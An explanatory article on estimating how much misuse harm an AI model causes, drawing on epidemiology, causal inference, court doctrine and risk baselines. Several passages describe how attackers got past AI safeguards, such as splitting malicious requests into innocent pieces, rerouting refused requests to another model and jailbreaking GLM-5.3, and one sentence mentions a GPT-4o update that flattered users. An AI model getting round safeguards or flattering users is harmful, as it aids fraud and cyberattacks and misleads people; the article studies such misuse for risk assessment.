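# How much misuse harm can be attributed to a specific AI model

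## What it means to ask how much harm a model caused

Attributing misuse harm to an AI model means working out how much of the harm done by its users would not have happened without the model. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computers or trying to build a weapon. Suppose a fraud ring uses a chatbot to write to its victims and steals $10 million. Without the chatbot, the ring would probably have stolen something, but probably less. The harm attributable to the chatbot is the difference between the two amounts, but the bank records show only the $10 million.

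Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies from the developer of the Claude models, describes a ring of this kind. An app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude wrote messages for invented people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who bought in-app coins to keep the conversations going. Claude did only part of the work. The studio hired real people to appear on live video calls and follow users on social media, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for those workers to send, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. Anthropic, which says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, counted people and messages but did not estimate how much money users lost. Such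 an estimate would do little to show how much of the harm Claude caused, since the workers and the other models also contributed to the losses.

### From release to harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) calls the events that lead from an AI system's deployment to someone being hurt a "chain of harm". For misuse, the chain has five links: someone gets access to a model, attempts a crime, gets some useful help from the model, succeeds, and does a certain amount of damage.

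Access is often easier than the developer intends. The dating studio reached Claude through resellers who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. In another of Anthropic's cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it, spent about three weeks using an access key they had stolen in an earlier intrusion. The number of attempts also depends partly on the model, because easy access to help may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried and lets others try more often.

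Whether a model helps with misuse depends on its abilities and its safeguards, the measures that stop or detect misuse, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian group, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the job into small, innocent-looking pieces. The safeguards barely hindered the dating studio, because its instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the scheme.

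Whether misuse succeeds and how much damage it does depend heavily on people who never touch the model. The studio's hired workers made the apps believable to users who had begun to doubt them. Defenders can also reduce the losses. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took up in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A victim of the same fraud, carried out with the same help from the same model, can lose all of the money or none of it depending on how quickly someone calls the bank.

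Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turn a similar chain into arithmetic for cyberattacks. Simplified, their calculation is:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Because the four factors multiply, a model that raised each by a fifth would roughly double the expected damage (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Murray and colleagues worked through nine kinds of attack and found that no single factor played the key role in the increase. An investigator who looks only at whether the model made attacks more likely to succeed can therefore miss much of its effect.

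At almost every link, something else could take the model's place. Hired writers can keep up a false romance, a search engine can find a technical manual, and other AI models can do either. The dating studio already had another company's language model in the same product. Anthropic describes that model as weaker, so it might have persuaded fewer people, and the harm without Claude would then have been smaller but not zero. In another case, a platform serving virologists automatically sent any requests that Claude refused on to a competitor's model. Anthropic does not claim that those scientists meant harm, but a fraud ring could reroute refused requests in the same way.

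How much anyone can find out about these links depends on how the developer distributes the model. A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can usually keep records, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can undo its release. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the provider of a closed model can monitor its use directly, while outside investigators have to gather evidence about openly distributed models from journalists' interviews, leaked chat logs and discussions on criminal forums.

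Even when a model is closed, its developer can monitor only the use of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, infers that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since they can choose open models or other providers. Some misuse also starts on a developer's systems and continues elsewhere. A Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used the model to design a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on models installed on site, so it kept running after Anthropic's ban stopped the design work.

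### Use, help, dependence and blame

People who ask how much harm a model caused may mean any of four questions, and evidence that answers one is often little help in answering the others.

Most published figures concern whether the attacker used the model. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to it that year. Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved, and the FBI thinks many people who lose money in investment scams do not realize how far it was. SecureWorld's news article *FBI* (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum. It may well be a minimum for losses in which criminals used AI, but not for losses that happened *because* of AI, since some of those victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam. The FBI also does not break down its figures by model, and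 Hoffmann notes that outside observers generally cannot tell which model underlies a harmful system. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe criminal uses such as scams and fraud as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

A person can use a model heavily and get little help from it. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's safeguards had confined that work to its weakest models, and the company judged that they provided limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The work had both protective and dangerous uses, and Anthropic does not claim that the researcher had bad intent. A large number of messages shows that the user put in effort, but judging how much the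 answers helped takes someone who knows the field.

A further question is whether the harm would have happened without the model, since a model can help a great deal with something the user could have done anyway. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers, but it did not test whether a search engine would have helped the students as much. Later studies that made such a comparison had mixed results.

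Answering this question requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if something specific had been different. "Without the model" can mean several things. If the dating studio had lost only its accounts, it would probably have bought new ones from the same resellers. If Claude had never existed, the studio might have moved its personas to the other company's model. Without any language models, it would have needed people to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or some 170,000 a day, and the scheme would surely have been much smaller. All three counterfactuals are legitimate, and Claude's effect is different in each. The choice also depends on how the model reached its users. For a closed model, it makes sense to ask what would change if the developer withdrew it next month. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, so the useful comparison is with a world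 in which the developer never released it.

Blame is a separate matter, because it depends on what people intended, what they could foresee and which precautions they owed to others. The members of a fraud ring are to blame for the whole $10 million even if they would have stolen half of it without the model. A developer may take every reasonable precaution and still supply the one tool a crime needed to succeed, while a reckless developer may add no harm because its users could easily have switched to an equally good model. Some people will find that last result hard to accept, which is a fair reason not to treat a causal estimate as a judgment of anyone's conduct.

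### Looking back and looking ahead

Attribution concerns harm that has already occurred. The outcome is known, at least roughly, and the uncertainty is about what would have happened without the model. Estimating future risk requires guessing both outcomes. A risk estimate also covers everyone who might misuse the model, so it can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to a particular crime.

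The risk of harm can differ from the harm that occurs. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. There is no known injury to attribute to anyone, yet the group's progress bears on the risk of one. Harm can also arise in a way nobody had assessed. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals who used encryption to hide. A careful estimate of the feared misuse would not have helped attribute the harm that followed.

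Different people need different estimates of a model's harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model and a regulator deciding which releases to restrict both need a forecast of the harm a release would add. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm, but they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. A court hearing a victim's claim looks back at one loss, and will often want to know what difference a specific act made, such as leaving out a filter, which is a narrower question than what effect the whole model had. Insurers need a forecast to set the premium and an attribution once a claim comes in.

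### A worked example

In an invented example, a thousand attackers each try once a year to break into a company's computers. Two AI models, A and B, could help them, and the number who succeed depends on which models exist.

| AI models available | Successful attacks per year (of 1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A alone | 50 |
| B alone | 50 |
| A and B | 56 |

Later sections reuse these four numbers. The example holds the number of attempts fixed and treats every successful attack as equally damaging, so the models affect only the chance that an attack succeeds. A and B are close substitutes, since either alone brings the total to 50. Having both raises it slightly more, perhaps because one model sometimes answers requests the other refuses, or because an attacker can split a job between them.

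Absolute risk is the total level of risk, which is 56 successful attacks a year when both models are available. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, the state of the world with which we compare the model's effect. Against a baseline with no AI, the marginal risk of A is 50 − 20 = 30 attacks. Against a baseline in which B is already available, it is 56 − 50 = 6, although A itself is the same. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, developers increasingly focus on marginal risk, and some have begun to measure it against their competitors' models. In this example, that change of baseline lowers A's marginal risk from 30 to 6.

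Uplift is how much access to a model improves a person's performance on a harmful or related task. Here A alone raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%, an uplift of three percentage points. Anthropic also uses the word for the extra harm itself, "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It helps to distinguish the two because the extra harm also depends on how many people with access attempt an attack. If only 100 of the thousand attackers had access to A, and nobody had B, the same uplift would add 3 successful attacks a year instead of 30.

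Only one of the four situations in the table actually happens. If both models are on the market, an investigator can count the 56 successful attacks, but the numbers in the other three rows have to come from experiments, comparisons or judgment. If every attacker used both models, A's records would show its use in all 56 attacks, even though removing A would have prevented only 6.

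## The attributable fraction and what it leaves out

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how many lung cancers smoking causes. They can count the smokers who get lung cancer but can't tell which of them would have avoided it without cigarettes, so they compare smokers with nonsmokers. Their measures apply to AI misuse if we treat use of a model as the exposure and a successful attack as the case.

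### Excess cases among users and in the whole population

The relative risk, or RR, is the risk of an outcome with an exposure divided by the risk without it. In the worked example, 5% of attackers succeed when A is the only model and everyone uses it, against 2% with no AI, so RR is 2.5. The excess fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. It depends only on RR:

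excess fraction = (risk with exposure − risk without) ÷ risk with exposure = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

For A this is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, which matches the count: 30 of the 50 successes are additional.

That figure covers only people who use A. If half the attackers use it, the 500 users succeed 25 times and the 500 others succeed 10 times. Without A the total would be 20, so A accounts for 15 of the 35 successes, or 43%. This is the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases, among exposed and unexposed people together, that would not have occurred without the exposure. Levin introduced the measure in 1953 to estimate how much smoking contributed to lung cancer, and Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, derives a formula for it. Let p be the share of people exposed. They run RR times the baseline risk and everyone else runs the baseline risk, so the average risk is 1 + p(RR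 − 1) times the baseline. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by the average gives:

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

With p at one half, this is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43% again. If a tenth of attackers used A, the result would be 13%, and if all of them did, it would equal the excess fraction of 60%. The share of attackers who use a model can matter more than how much it helps each of them. A model that made success ten times as likely but was used by 2% of attackers would account for 15% of all successes, while one that made success 1.5 times as likely and was used by 80% would account for 29%.

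Benichou also gives a version that starts from the cases, in which the population fraction equals the share of cases with exposure multiplied by the excess fraction. In the example, 25 of the 35 successful attackers used A, so the population fraction is 60% of 25/35, or 43%. The FBI's 4% figure for losses in complaints that mention AI covers only the first factor, the share with exposure.

The result also depends on who counts as exposed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that a broader definition of exposure raises the population fraction whenever the people it adds have a higher risk than those left unexposed. At the extreme, an analyst could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15. Similarly, counting every attacker who ever opened a chatbot will usually attribute a larger share of harm to AI than counting only those for whom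 a model wrote working code.

### Causal pies

Both fractions come from comparing totals, and neither describes how an exposure leads to a case. For that, many epidemiologists use a model that Rothman proposed in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains it with a light switch. The light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, though people think of the switch as the cause. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together bring about the outcome, all of them necessary to the set, and each condition is a component cause. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie with one slice per component, and the outcome occurs when any pie is complete.

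Different combinations of causes can each be enough for a break-in. One might consist of a willing attacker, attack code that model A wrote, a server without the latest security fixes, and nobody watching the logs. Another might need only the attacker, a stolen password, and an account with no second login check. Model A plays no part in the second combination, so some break-ins would continue without it. In the first, fixing the server would prevent the break-in just as surely as removing the model. The same break-in therefore counts toward both the model's attributable fraction and the unfixed server's, so the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%.

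In this model, a cause can also be strong in one place and weak in another. Rothman and Greenland describe chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, because only one breed gets it, while a farmer who keeps only that breed but varies the feed will attribute it to the corn.

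Similarly, suppose all 30 of A's additional successes depend on unfixed servers, and companies then fix two thirds of those servers. A would now add 10 successes instead of 30. Its RR would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 and its excess fraction from 60% to 33%, although nobody had changed the model. An RR from one group of attackers and targets may be wrong for another group, or for the same group a year later.

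### Cases that would have happened anyway

Twenty of the 50 successes in the example would have occurred without A, but A may still have contributed to them. An attacker might break in with code that A wrote even though he could have bought similar code from a criminal forum. Whether to attribute that break-in to A depends on what "attribute" means. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) found that textbooks had used the word in incompatible ways.

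They separated excess cases, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure helped cause the outcome. Every excess case is also etiologic, but an etiologic case may be one that would have occurred by that date anyway. The etiologic fraction is the share of exposed cases that are etiologic. For A it could be as low as 60%, if the other 20 attackers got nothing useful from the model, or as high as 100%, if every attacker used A's code to break in.

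The true value within that range can't be determined from the totals. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, compared with 18 who would have done so without the radiation. One possibility is that the radiation caused harmful mutations in six men and did nothing to the rest, in which case the excess and etiologic fractions are both 25%. Another is that it brought every man's leukemia forward by five years. Six cases that would have occurred after the 20-year mark then occur before it, so the excess fraction is still 25%, but the radiation contributed to all 24 cases and the etiologic fraction is 100%. Because the counts are the same in both scenarios, a larger study could not distinguish between them without knowledge of the biology.

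It may be easier to establish that an AI model contributed to an attack than that radiation started a tumor. Nothing in a tumor shows whether radiation started it, but an investigator can sometimes match the code found on a broken-into server with code in a model's records. A match would be good evidence that the model contributed, but it would not show whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. Investigators of AI misuse may therefore often know more about the etiologic fraction than about the excess fraction, whereas in medicine the reverse is usually true.

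Which of the two to use depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know how many break-ins a restriction on A would prevent needs the excess fraction, because attacks that would succeed without A will continue. An investigator explaining how a particular break-in happened would give an incomplete account by ignoring A's code just because other code would have worked.

### The probability of necessity

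The excess fraction describes a group. The corresponding quantity for a single case is the probability of necessity, the probability that a case which followed an exposure would not have occurred without it. For one of A's 50 successes picked at random, this probability is 30 out of 50, or 60%, if A never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. The condition matters because the 30 additional successes are a net figure, 50 minus 20, and if A does spoil some attacks, 30 is not the number of successes that needed A.

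A model can cause attacks to fail that would have succeeded without it. It may report a software flaw that does not exist, or its developer may notice the attack and warn the target. Suppose 20 attacks would have succeeded without model A, and 50 succeed with it. If A causes 5 of the 20 to fail, then only 15 of the 50 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 35, or 70%, depended on A. If A causes all 20 to fail, then all 50 depended on it.

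Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, the online version of a paper from 2000, proved how narrow a range the data allow. When users do not differ from non-users in their chances, and RR is at least 1, the limits are:

1 − 1/RR ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (chance of failure without exposure ÷ chance of success with it)

For A, the lower limit is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. The ratio on the right is 0.98 ÷ 0.05, which is above 1, so the upper limit is 100%. Narrowing this range with the same data requires a further assumption. The usual one is monotonicity, which here means that A never prevents a success. If that holds, the probability is exactly 60%.

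Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) suggest in *The Probability of Causation* that monotonicity may be too strong an assumption. Data can sometimes refute it, for instance by showing that the exposure lowers the risk overall, but can't confirm it, because nobody can observe the same attack both with and without the model. For A, a figure somewhat above 60% is quite plausible, but the upper end of the range is hard to believe, because A would have to ruin every attack that would have worked without it.

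The probability of necessity has the same range as the etiologic fraction, 60% to 100%, but for a different reason. It is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the 50 successes would have happened anyway, whereas the uncertainty in the etiologic fraction arises because A may have contributed to successes that would have happened anyway.

Evidence about the steps between exposure and outcome can narrow the range. Dawid and colleagues use an invented aspirin trial in which 30% of headaches clear up with the drug and 12% without it. The RR is again 2.5, and the limits are again 60% and 100%. In one of their numerical examples, the drug works entirely through one intermediate step, and data on that step reduce the upper limit to 76% but leave the lower limit unchanged. For a break-in, the intermediate step might be whether the attacker obtained working attack code. *Bounding Probabilities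 of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this work, showing that even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can tighten Tian and Pearl's limits.

### The doubled-risk rule in court

Legal and medical writers often use the term "probability of causation", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Dawid and colleagues use it for the probability of necessity. Greenland and Robins use it for the etiologic fraction, meaning the chance that the exposure contributed to a randomly chosen case. They give the example of a soldier shot dead by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet certainly caused his death, so the probability of causation in their sense is 100%. But if the shell would have killed him anyway, the probability that he would have survived the battle without the bullet is zero.

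Civil courts generally have to decide whether causation is more likely than not, and some judges have used relative risk (RR) as a shortcut. They reason that if RR is above 2, the excess fraction is above 50%, so the exposure probably caused any given case. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 California judgment about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that an RR above 2 was enough for a plaintiff to prove causation.

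English judges have disagreed about the rule. Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, recount how Lady Justice Smith wrote in 2009 that a claimant could succeed by showing that the defendant had at least doubled the risk. They suggest she probably meant *more* than doubled, since exact doubling gives only even odds that the defendant caused the harm. When the case, *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, reached the Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Rodger told courts not to follow her guidance, but his colleagues took differing views and the test survived. Ten years later, the Ministry of Defence argued that a claim over multiple sclerosis had to fail unless the claimant's exposure had more than doubled his risk.

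If users and non-users are comparable, the shortcut is sound for an RR above 2, because the probability of necessity can't be lower than 1 − 1/RR. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative for this reason. But a court is wrong to treat an RR *below* 2 as proof that the exposure probably did not cause the harm. Suppose A had raised the number of successes from 20 to 36. RR would be 1.8 and the excess fraction 44%, so a court applying the rule this way would reject every victim's claim. Yet 44% is only the lower limit of the probability of necessity, and A's code might have contributed to all 36 break-ins.

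According to Greenland (1999), *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat the attributable fraction as the probability of causation without qualification. By 1999 the error had entered precedents and legislation. It matters more because courts also count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Under that definition the relevant quantity is the etiologic fraction, and using the excess fraction instead favors the defendant.

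The mistake can also hurt the company. In a hypothetical case from Laleng and Feeny, a woman develops a blood clot after a long flight, and her insurer refuses to pay because her policy excludes clots caused by long flights. A review of the evidence put the RR at 1.7, which makes the lower limit 41%, so the insurer would lose under a strict doubling rule. Laleng and Feeny argue that no fixed cut-off can decide such a case, because the study leaves out what is specific to the claimant.

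Knowing more about the individual can change the answer a lot. In another example, Dawid and colleagues describe a treatment with an overall RR of 2, which gives a lower limit of 50%. In one half of the patients, the treatment raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60%, so the lower limit is 80%. In the other half, it lowers the recovery rate, and the lower limit is zero. Similarly, if A mainly helps beginners, a victim with evidence that the attacker was a beginner has a stronger case than the average suggests. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for US judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. In their view, epidemiology cannot settle specific causation from group studies, although courts still have to decide it.

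An all-or-nothing rule also gets the total compensation wrong. With an RR of 2.5, all 50 victims would recover their full losses, although only 30 of the attacks were additional. With an RR of 1.8, none of the 36 would recover anything, although 16 were additional. In the 1980s Senator Orrin Hatch proposed paying each victim the attributable fraction of the loss instead, so that A's victims would each receive 60%. Greenland and Robins object that the proposal doesn't specify which fraction to pay. If everyone the exposure harmed deserves compensation, the right share is the etiologic fraction, which might be 100%.

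### When attackers choose, share and adapt

Most of these measures come from studies of disease, where one person's exposure usually does little to change anyone else's risk. Attackers, however, pick their tools, pass them on and react to their victims' defenses. Benichou says the population fraction can be read as the share of cases that removing an exposure would prevent only if the estimate is unbiased, the exposure causes the outcome, and removing it leaves other risk factors unchanged. Levine adds that someone must be able to name an action that would lower exposed people's risk to that of unexposed people and change nothing else. Dieting and liposuction would both reduce obesity, she notes, but they would not prevent the same number of deaths. Closing attackers' accounts and removing A's ability to write code would likewise prevent different numbers of break-ins.

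The most obviously doubtful condition is that users and non-users are alike. An attacker may use a model because he is skilled and wants to work faster, or because he can't write code himself. In the hypothetical cases below, half of the 1,000 attackers use A, and without it the 1,000 would succeed 20 times in total, as before.

| Who chooses A | Success rate of users | Success rate of non-users | What users' rate would be without A | Excess fraction from comparing users with non-users | True excess fraction |
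|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 5% | 1% | 3% | 80% | 40% |
| Unskilled attackers | 4% | 3% | 1% | 25% | 75% |

When skilled attackers prefer model A, the simple comparison puts A's share of the harm at twice its true value, because it counts the effect of their skill as an effect of A. The comparison misses most of A's effect when unskilled attackers prefer it.

Tian and Pearl show how to correct for this if A never prevents a success. The corrected fraction is the total number of successes minus the number expected if nobody had A, divided by the number of successes among users. With skilled users that is (30 − 20) ÷ 25, or 40%, and with unskilled users it is (35 − 20) ÷ 20, or 75%. The correction only needs an experiment on how attackers fare without A, but the participants must resemble the whole population of attackers. This condition is hard to meet because criminals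 rarely volunteer for experiments.

Their own example, which uses invented data, shows how misleading an experiment can be when people normally choose for themselves. In a trial that assigned a drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took it died, against 14 of every 1,000 who did not. The excess fraction was 12.5%, so the drug looked nearly harmless. Among 2,000 patients who made their own choice, half took the drug, and 2 of them died, against 28 of those who avoided it, so the drug looked protective. But the trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and 30 did die. The two additional deaths equal all the deaths among people who chose the drug, so the drug killed both of them. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, and those who took it would otherwise have survived. A randomized study of A could similarly find a small average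 effect even if the attackers who seek out A are the ones who can't succeed without it.

Comparing users with non-users also gives the wrong attributable fraction when one attacker's use of a model affects other attackers. Suppose that without A, all 1,000 attackers would succeed 2% of the time. Half of them use A and succeed 5% of the time, and some of these users sell their attack code to non-users, whose success rate rises to 3%. There are now 40 successes instead of 20, so A accounts for half of them. Levin's formula with the observed RR of 5/3 gives only 25%, because it treats the non-users' 3% as the risk in a world without A. The surveillance platform that a consultant in Mali designed with Claude raises the same problem, since officers who run the finished platform may never have used Claude.

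Levin's formula can also overstate A's share when defenders respond to attacks. If news of AI-assisted attacks leads companies to tighten their security, and the non-users' success rate falls to 1% while users still succeed 5% of the time, A accounts for 10 of the 30 successes, or 33%. Levin's formula would give 67%. In both cases, the non-users' success rate is no longer what it would be in a world without A.

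A model can add attackers, whereas smoking doesn't add people to the population that can get lung cancer. Suppose A attracted 200 newcomers in addition to the original thousand attackers, and all 1,200 used it. There would be 60 successes, 40 of them additional, so the true excess fraction would be 67%. The RR per attempt would still be 2.5, which implies an excess fraction of only 60%, because that calculation counts some of the newcomers' successes as ones they would have had without A.

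Timing causes a different kind of error. If A lets an attacker break in during March instead of October, the count of the year's break-ins doesn't change. Greenland and Robins show how far the etiologic fraction can exceed the excess fraction, using an example where an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. The etiologic fraction is 100%, because the exposure hastens every death. But if deaths occur at a constant rate, the excess fraction is only 27% after a period equal to the average unexposed lifespan, and it keeps shrinking as more people reach the point where they would have died anyway. For harms where timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the time lost directly, for example in years of life. An equivalent for AI misuse might be the number of months by which a model shortens a weapons project, since defenders could have used those months to prepare.

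The count misses less of the effect of hastening when an attacker can start again. Unlike death, which happens only once per person, fraud can be repeated. A fraud ring that needs six weeks per victim instead of twelve can defraud twice as many people in a year, and a yearly count will include the additional victims. The omission is most serious for single large projects, such as building a weapon, and for short studies that end before attackers use the time saved for new attacks.

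Finally, all of these fractions count cases, and some cases do far more damage than others. Suppose 49 of A's 50 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the last costs $45.1 million, for a total of $50 million. The excess fraction is 60% whether or not the largest attack is one of the 30 additional attacks, but their share of the total cost changes. If the largest attack would have happened without A, and A did not make any attack more costly, the 30 additional attacks cost $3 million, or 6% of the total. If the largest attack is one of the 30, they cost $48 million, or 96%.

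A model can also increase the damage from an attack that would have happened anyway. If a fraud ring steals $10 million with a chatbot and would have stolen $5 million without one, the count of additional frauds doesn't change, but half of the stolen money is additional. An analyst can deal with both problems by measuring money instead of cases, which means subtracting the loss expected without the model from the total loss, then dividing the result by the total loss. This estimate is much less stable. In the example with the huge attack, it depends almost entirely on what would have happened in one break-in without the model, and the other 49 provide little evidence about that.

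## What the model is compared with

To subtract the harm that would have happened without a model, an analyst has to decide which act to assume never happened and what attackers could have used instead.

The measured harm of a medical treatment also depends on what the treatment is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the usual philosophical definition, which compares how a person fares after an action with how they would have fared without it. The paper then replaces the absence of the action with a stated default action. The natural default is a placebo for the harm a drug does, and what doctors would normally have decided for a negligent decision. In one of the paper's examples, a disease kills half of untreated patients, and 80 in 100 survive with either of two treatments. Each treatment saves 30 more patients in 100 than no treatment does,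 but no more than the other treatment. Similarly, model A in the worked example adds 30 successful attacks a year if model B does not exist and 6 if it does, and both figures are correct.

### Which act to undo

A model's developer could have acted differently in at least four ways: never releasing the model, releasing it later, releasing it with stronger safeguards, or withdrawing it after release. Only closed models can be withdrawn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

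Stronger safeguards also achieve less in an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government center that tests AI models, points out in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those did in tests. An analyst who assumes that better refusals would have prevented the harm will therefore probably overestimate their effect. It may be more useful to compare the model with a version trained differently, for example without dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that some developers of open models have greatly reduced their models' knowledge of biological risks in this way, though one attempt with gpt-oss did not work.

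### What else attackers could use

The simplest baseline is a world with no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and experts' comments, then estimates how much the models add. The result covers everything AI contributes, but the historical record becomes a less reliable baseline every year. Attackers and defenders have changed since 2022 for many reasons besides AI, so the number of break-ins without AI today would differ from the number in 2022.

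Experiments usually use a baseline close to a world without AI. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of uplift in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons typically compare a model's answers with what people can find through an internet search.

Other analysts choose a date and compare a new model with the tools available then, such as the AI models of 2023. A 2023 baseline is higher than a baseline of no AI, because GPT-4 came out in March of that year. Only the AI tools should stay at their 2023 level. If the analyst compares attacks on today's banks with attacks on the banks of 2023, any improvement in the banks' security will make the new model look less harmful than it is.

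A developer can also compare a new model with its previous one. GovAI gives the example of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in 2024 compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one. This comparison works well for users who would otherwise have kept the old version, but it doesn't show whether the old version was already dangerous.

GovAI worries most about using a competitor's model as the baseline. It considers this unusual outside AI, since an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does have a related principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to those already in use, and attackers can choose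 among them or use several.

Finally, an analyst can compare a model with the best one available. For misuse, the right baseline is the best model that will help an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with similar abilities. Judged by ability alone, GLM-5.3 added little to what already existed. But in simulated attacks, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do. The researchers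 work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their reasoning holds for any pair of models like these.

Comparing models without considering how accessible they are can lead to too little testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and standard procedures for those that equal them. Under that rule, a model like GLM-5.3 would not qualify for the most intensive tests, although it may have greatly expanded what attackers could use. The framework also offers a better criterion, whether an open model merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically.

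### Fixed and moving baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two groups. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only technology from 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. The important difference is that a pre-AI baseline stays fixed at one date, while a post-AI baseline takes in other AI models as they appear.

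A fixed baseline is good for measuring how much more dangerous AI has made the world. With both A and B on the market, there are 56 successful attacks a year instead of 20, and a government deciding how much to spend on defense should plan for all 36 additional attacks. A moving baseline is better for judging a single decision. If B is already available and will remain so, blocking A would prevent 6 attacks a year, and a regulator who expected to prevent 30 would be overestimating the benefit.

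Confusing the two can change a decision. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a possible limit on how many percentage points the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage with an AI system may rise. US aviation rules instead limit the total risk: failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Unlike a limit on the total, a limit on the increase requires a baseline. If a regulator allowed A to add at most 10 successful attacks a year, A would fail against a baseline with no AI but pass once B was released and included in the baseline.

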